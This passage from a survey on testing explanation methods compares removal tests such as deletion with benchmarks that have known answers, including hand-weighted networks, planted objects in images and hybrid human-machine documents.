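Coverage may be low partly because the explanation could select so few nodes. The team kept the top 1, 3, 5 or 7 nodes, and a single node cannot cover three lines, so they also calculated the highest coverage possible for each setting.

Another example, from the widely used data-transfer program curl, is harder to excuse. ReVeal correctly flagged a function that was fixed by changing `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`, but none of the five graph-based methods highlighted that line.

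Cheng and colleagues blame both the explanation methods and the detectors. Their evidence against the detectors doesn't depend on any explanation. They repaired some vulnerable functions by hand and ran the detectors again. The detectors still classified many of the repaired functions as vulnerable, but raised fewer false alarms on the official patches. This suggests that the detectors had learned to recognise familiar kinds of patches rather than the absence of a flaw.

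The crash study lacks evidence of this kind. If a detector still raises an alarm after the flaw is gone, something else in the code is enough to trigger it, and a faithful explanation should point to that code. An explanation with low coverage may then be correct. The repairs do not show how much of the low coverage has this cause, because they test the detectors and not the individual explanations.

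### Networks with a known mechanism

To find out whether a removal test misjudges faithfulness, researchers need to know which features the model uses, not just which features could solve the task. One approach is to create training data in which only certain features reveal the class. But a network trained on such data may use only some of those features, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrate in *AttributionLab*. They trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. It was still always right when shown only the objects near the edge, but when shown only the central objects, its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. It would therefore have been wrong to assume that the network relied on both objects because both revealed the class.

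They therefore set the weights of their networks by hand. Their main network takes an image with patches of four colours on a dark grey background and identifies which of the four covers the most pixels. For each colour, it has a unit that checks the red, green and blue values, adds up the matches and subtracts 2, so the result is positive only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels.

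This design determines the correct attribution. Every pixel of the winning colour contributes equally in favour of the prediction, every pixel of another patch colour contributes equally against it, and the background contributes nothing. If $a_j$ is the relevance score of pixel j and $g_j$ is its correct value, the explanation's precision and recall are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

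Precision is the share of total relevance that lies on contributing pixels. Recall is how much of the correct attribution the explanation recovers. Zhang and colleagues combine the two into an F1 score and set the pass mark at 0.5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Passes with the background colour as its reference, fails with black |
| Occlusion | Passes with the background colour as its replacement, fails with black |
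| LIME | Passes with two of three ways of dividing the image into regions |
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP based on DeepLift | Passes if the sign is ignored, fails on positive and negative pixels separately |
| Grad-CAM | Passes on positive pixels |
| IBA, which restricts the information passing through a layer | Passes on positive pixels |
| ExPerturb, which searches for the most important region | Passes on positive pixels |

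The last three methods produce blurred maps with only positive scores, so Zhang and colleagues compared those maps with a smoothed version of the positive pixels. Passing shows only that a method works on this network, but failing is more informative because the network is simple and uses ordinary components.

The black reference has the value 0 in each colour channel and the background has the value 20, on a scale from 0 to 255. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the network has extra units that respond to any colour it was not designed for and disturb the count. Zhang and colleagues added these units to imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar inputs.

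### Removal tests compared with the known answer

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether removal tests ranked the methods correctly. They did for a simpler network, which counts white pixels on a black background and gives the remainder when the count is divided by 30. The test replaced pixels with black, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from the answer key. LRP, which uses no replacement values, had the same deletion score as Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP.

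This agreement partly results from how they adapted the test. They counted a removal as successful if the remainder changed, which happens exactly when the removed pixel was white, so the test was checking each pixel against the known correct answer.

On the colour network, they used the standard deletion test and again replaced pixels with black, although the background was now dark grey. The ranking was very different from that of the answer key:

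| Method | Rank by answer key | Rank by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 3 |
| IBA | 2 | 8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 4 |
| ExPerturb | 4 | 7 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 6 |

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings, but the ranks in the table give −0.19. The published figure may include methods that the table leaves out. Either way, the method that ranked first in the deletion test was among the worst according to the answer key.

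They attribute the disagreement to the network's reaction to unfamiliar colours. They cite a rise in the correlation to 0.61 in a version without this reaction. However, the deletion test ranked the eight methods in the same order in both versions. Only the ranking from the answer key changed, because the key covered the positive pixels in one case and all contributing pixels in the other. The higher correlation for deletion is therefore not evidence that unfamiliar colours caused the problem. The insertion test supports their explanation more, since its ranking did change, but the change of answer key affects that comparison too.

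Integrated Gradients came first on the deletion test, even though the answer key ranks its explanation near the bottom. This could be a clear case of a matching advantage. If its reference was black, it measured the network's reaction to the same colour that the test used. But the paper is inconsistent about the reference, giving it as the background colour in the list of settings and as black in the discussion of the results.

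This answer key also depends on a reference, the background colour, because Zhang and colleagues define a pixel's contribution by the effect of adding it to the background or removing it. Turning a background pixel black changes the network's output, so the pixel does matter relative to black. Integrated Gradients with a black reference may describe this correctly and still fail the test. The background colour is arguably a better reference than black here, since the designers built the network to ignore it, but a trained network has no neutral value set by design.

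### Planted objects

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used trained networks and a weaker ground truth. Their benchmark, BAM, consists of 100,000 images made by pasting one of ten kinds of object, such as a dog or a backpack, into one of ten kinds of scene. They trained one network to recognise the object and another to recognise the scene.

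They then checked what each network used:

| Network | Complete image | Without the object | Without the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object classifier | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Scene classifier | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

With ten classes, chance accuracy is 10%. The object matters more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, so a good explanation method should give it more relevance for the object classifier. The key covers only this comparison, not the correct score of any pixel.

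This evidence also comes from a removal test, applied to a whole dataset. Removing the object restores the original photograph of the scene, which avoids an unrealistic replacement. Removing the scene leaves a grey background, but the object classifier remained accurate on those images, so the grey did not seem to impair it.

Yang and Kim compared the methods in three ways:

- They measured how much more relevance the object received in the object classifier than in the scene classifier. TCAV and Grad-CAM did best. TCAV measures how sensitive a network is to a concept such as "dog" and does not score individual pixels.
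- They checked whether the scene classifier's explanation gave an object less relevance than the part of the scene it covered. Grad-CAM and plain gradients were right most often.
- They added a dog to a scene and adjusted its pixels until the network's output was almost the same as before. Except for Grad-CAM and plain gradients, most methods gave the region much more relevance in over 80% of the images.

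Plain gradients did well in the last two comparisons but poorly in the first. Knowing which features matter more therefore does not give a single ranking of methods, because the ranking also depends on what someone wants from the explanation.

In another experiment, Yang and Kim varied how informative the dog was. When only images of bamboo forests contained dogs during training, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten kinds of scene contained dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The relevance that Grad-CAM and TCAV gave to the dog followed this pattern closely, while guided backpropagation outlined the dog whether or not it mattered.

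Besides the problem of out-of-distribution inputs, Yang and Kim object that removal tests assume a single set of important features, when there may be several. They did not run a removal test on their own methods, so BAM does not show whether DA would have ranked those methods correctly.

### Planted sentences

For text, *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) compares a removal test with a test that has an answer key. It uses LIME, SHAP and Anchor to explain the decisions of three detectors. An Anchor explanation is a rule, such as a set of words whose presence makes the same decision very likely.

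The removal test deletes up to 100 of the most important tokens and tracks the detector's accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues warn that missing words may be a sign of human writing. In a separate experiment, they found that inserting random tokens also made a text look more human to the detectors. Removing words could therefore easily change a "machine" decision to "human", whichever words the explanation selected, and reinforce a decision that was already "human".

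The other test doesn't require deleting any words. It uses hybrid documents, which mix sentences by people with sentences by a language model. When the detector classifies a document as machine-generated, the explanation counts as a hit if its most important token comes from a machine-generated sentence.

SHAP did best across the automated measures, which include both tests. Neither LIME nor Anchor consistently beat the other. Only one of the tests deletes words, so SHAP's lead is less likely to come from the deletions alone.

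The answer key for hybrid documents records who wrote each sentence. Schoenegger and colleagues assume that the detector bases its decision on sentences from the class it predicts, but a detector might classify a document as machine-generated because of a stiff sentence that a person wrote. A faithful explanation would then point to that sentence and be scored as a miss. Guessing can also score well. If seven of ten equally long sentences are machine-generated and the detector predicts "machine", a random token has a 70% chance of a hit.

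They also tested whether explanations helped people predict the detector's decisions. Participants guessed the decisions, saw explanations for other documents, and guessed again. They rated LIME's explanations as the most useful, but became worse at predicting the detector after seeing them. SHAP's explanations helped most. Because participants had to predict the detector and not the true author, this result is evidence about how the explanations relate to the model. It also shows that people can badly misjudge how useful an explanation is when they go by its appeal.

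### What each answer key can settle

The answer keys differ in how much they reveal about the model:

| Answer key | What it can settle | What it needs before it can test faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and labelled lines | Whether an explanation helps to find the flaw | Evidence that the detector relies on the flaw |
| Planted sentences | Whether an explanation points to text from the predicted class | Evidence that the detector relies on that text |
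| Planted objects | Whether an explanation reflects a known difference in importance | A check that the networks differ as intended, which BAM includes |
| Hand-set weights | Whether an explanation matches a known computation | A justified reference, and evidence that the result applies to trained networks |

Hand-set weights can also settle some comparisons that a crossed test leaves undecided. Suppose a network counts orange pixels and outputs 5 for an image in which pixel A is orange and pixel B is background. Replacing A with the background colour lowers the output by 1. B already has that colour, so replacing it changes nothing. Black disturbs the network, and replacing A with black lowers the output by only 0.5, while replacing B with black lowers it by 2. The table gives DA₁ for occlusion with each replacement, where lower is better.

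| Replacement used by occlusion | Removed first | Test with background colour | Test with black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | A | 4 | 4.5 |
| Black | B | 5 | 3 |

Each explanation wins the test that matches it, so we can't tell from the scores alone which is better. We can tell from the design, because the network counts A and ignores B. The explanation that ranks the pixels wrongly leads by 1.5 on the black test.

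Zhang and colleagues ran part of this comparison on a full-sized image. They computed Integrated Gradients with both references and knew the correct attribution, but they ran the deletion test on the colour network with black as the only replacement. Repeating the test with the background colour would show how far a wrong explanation can outscore the right one when its reference matches the replacement.
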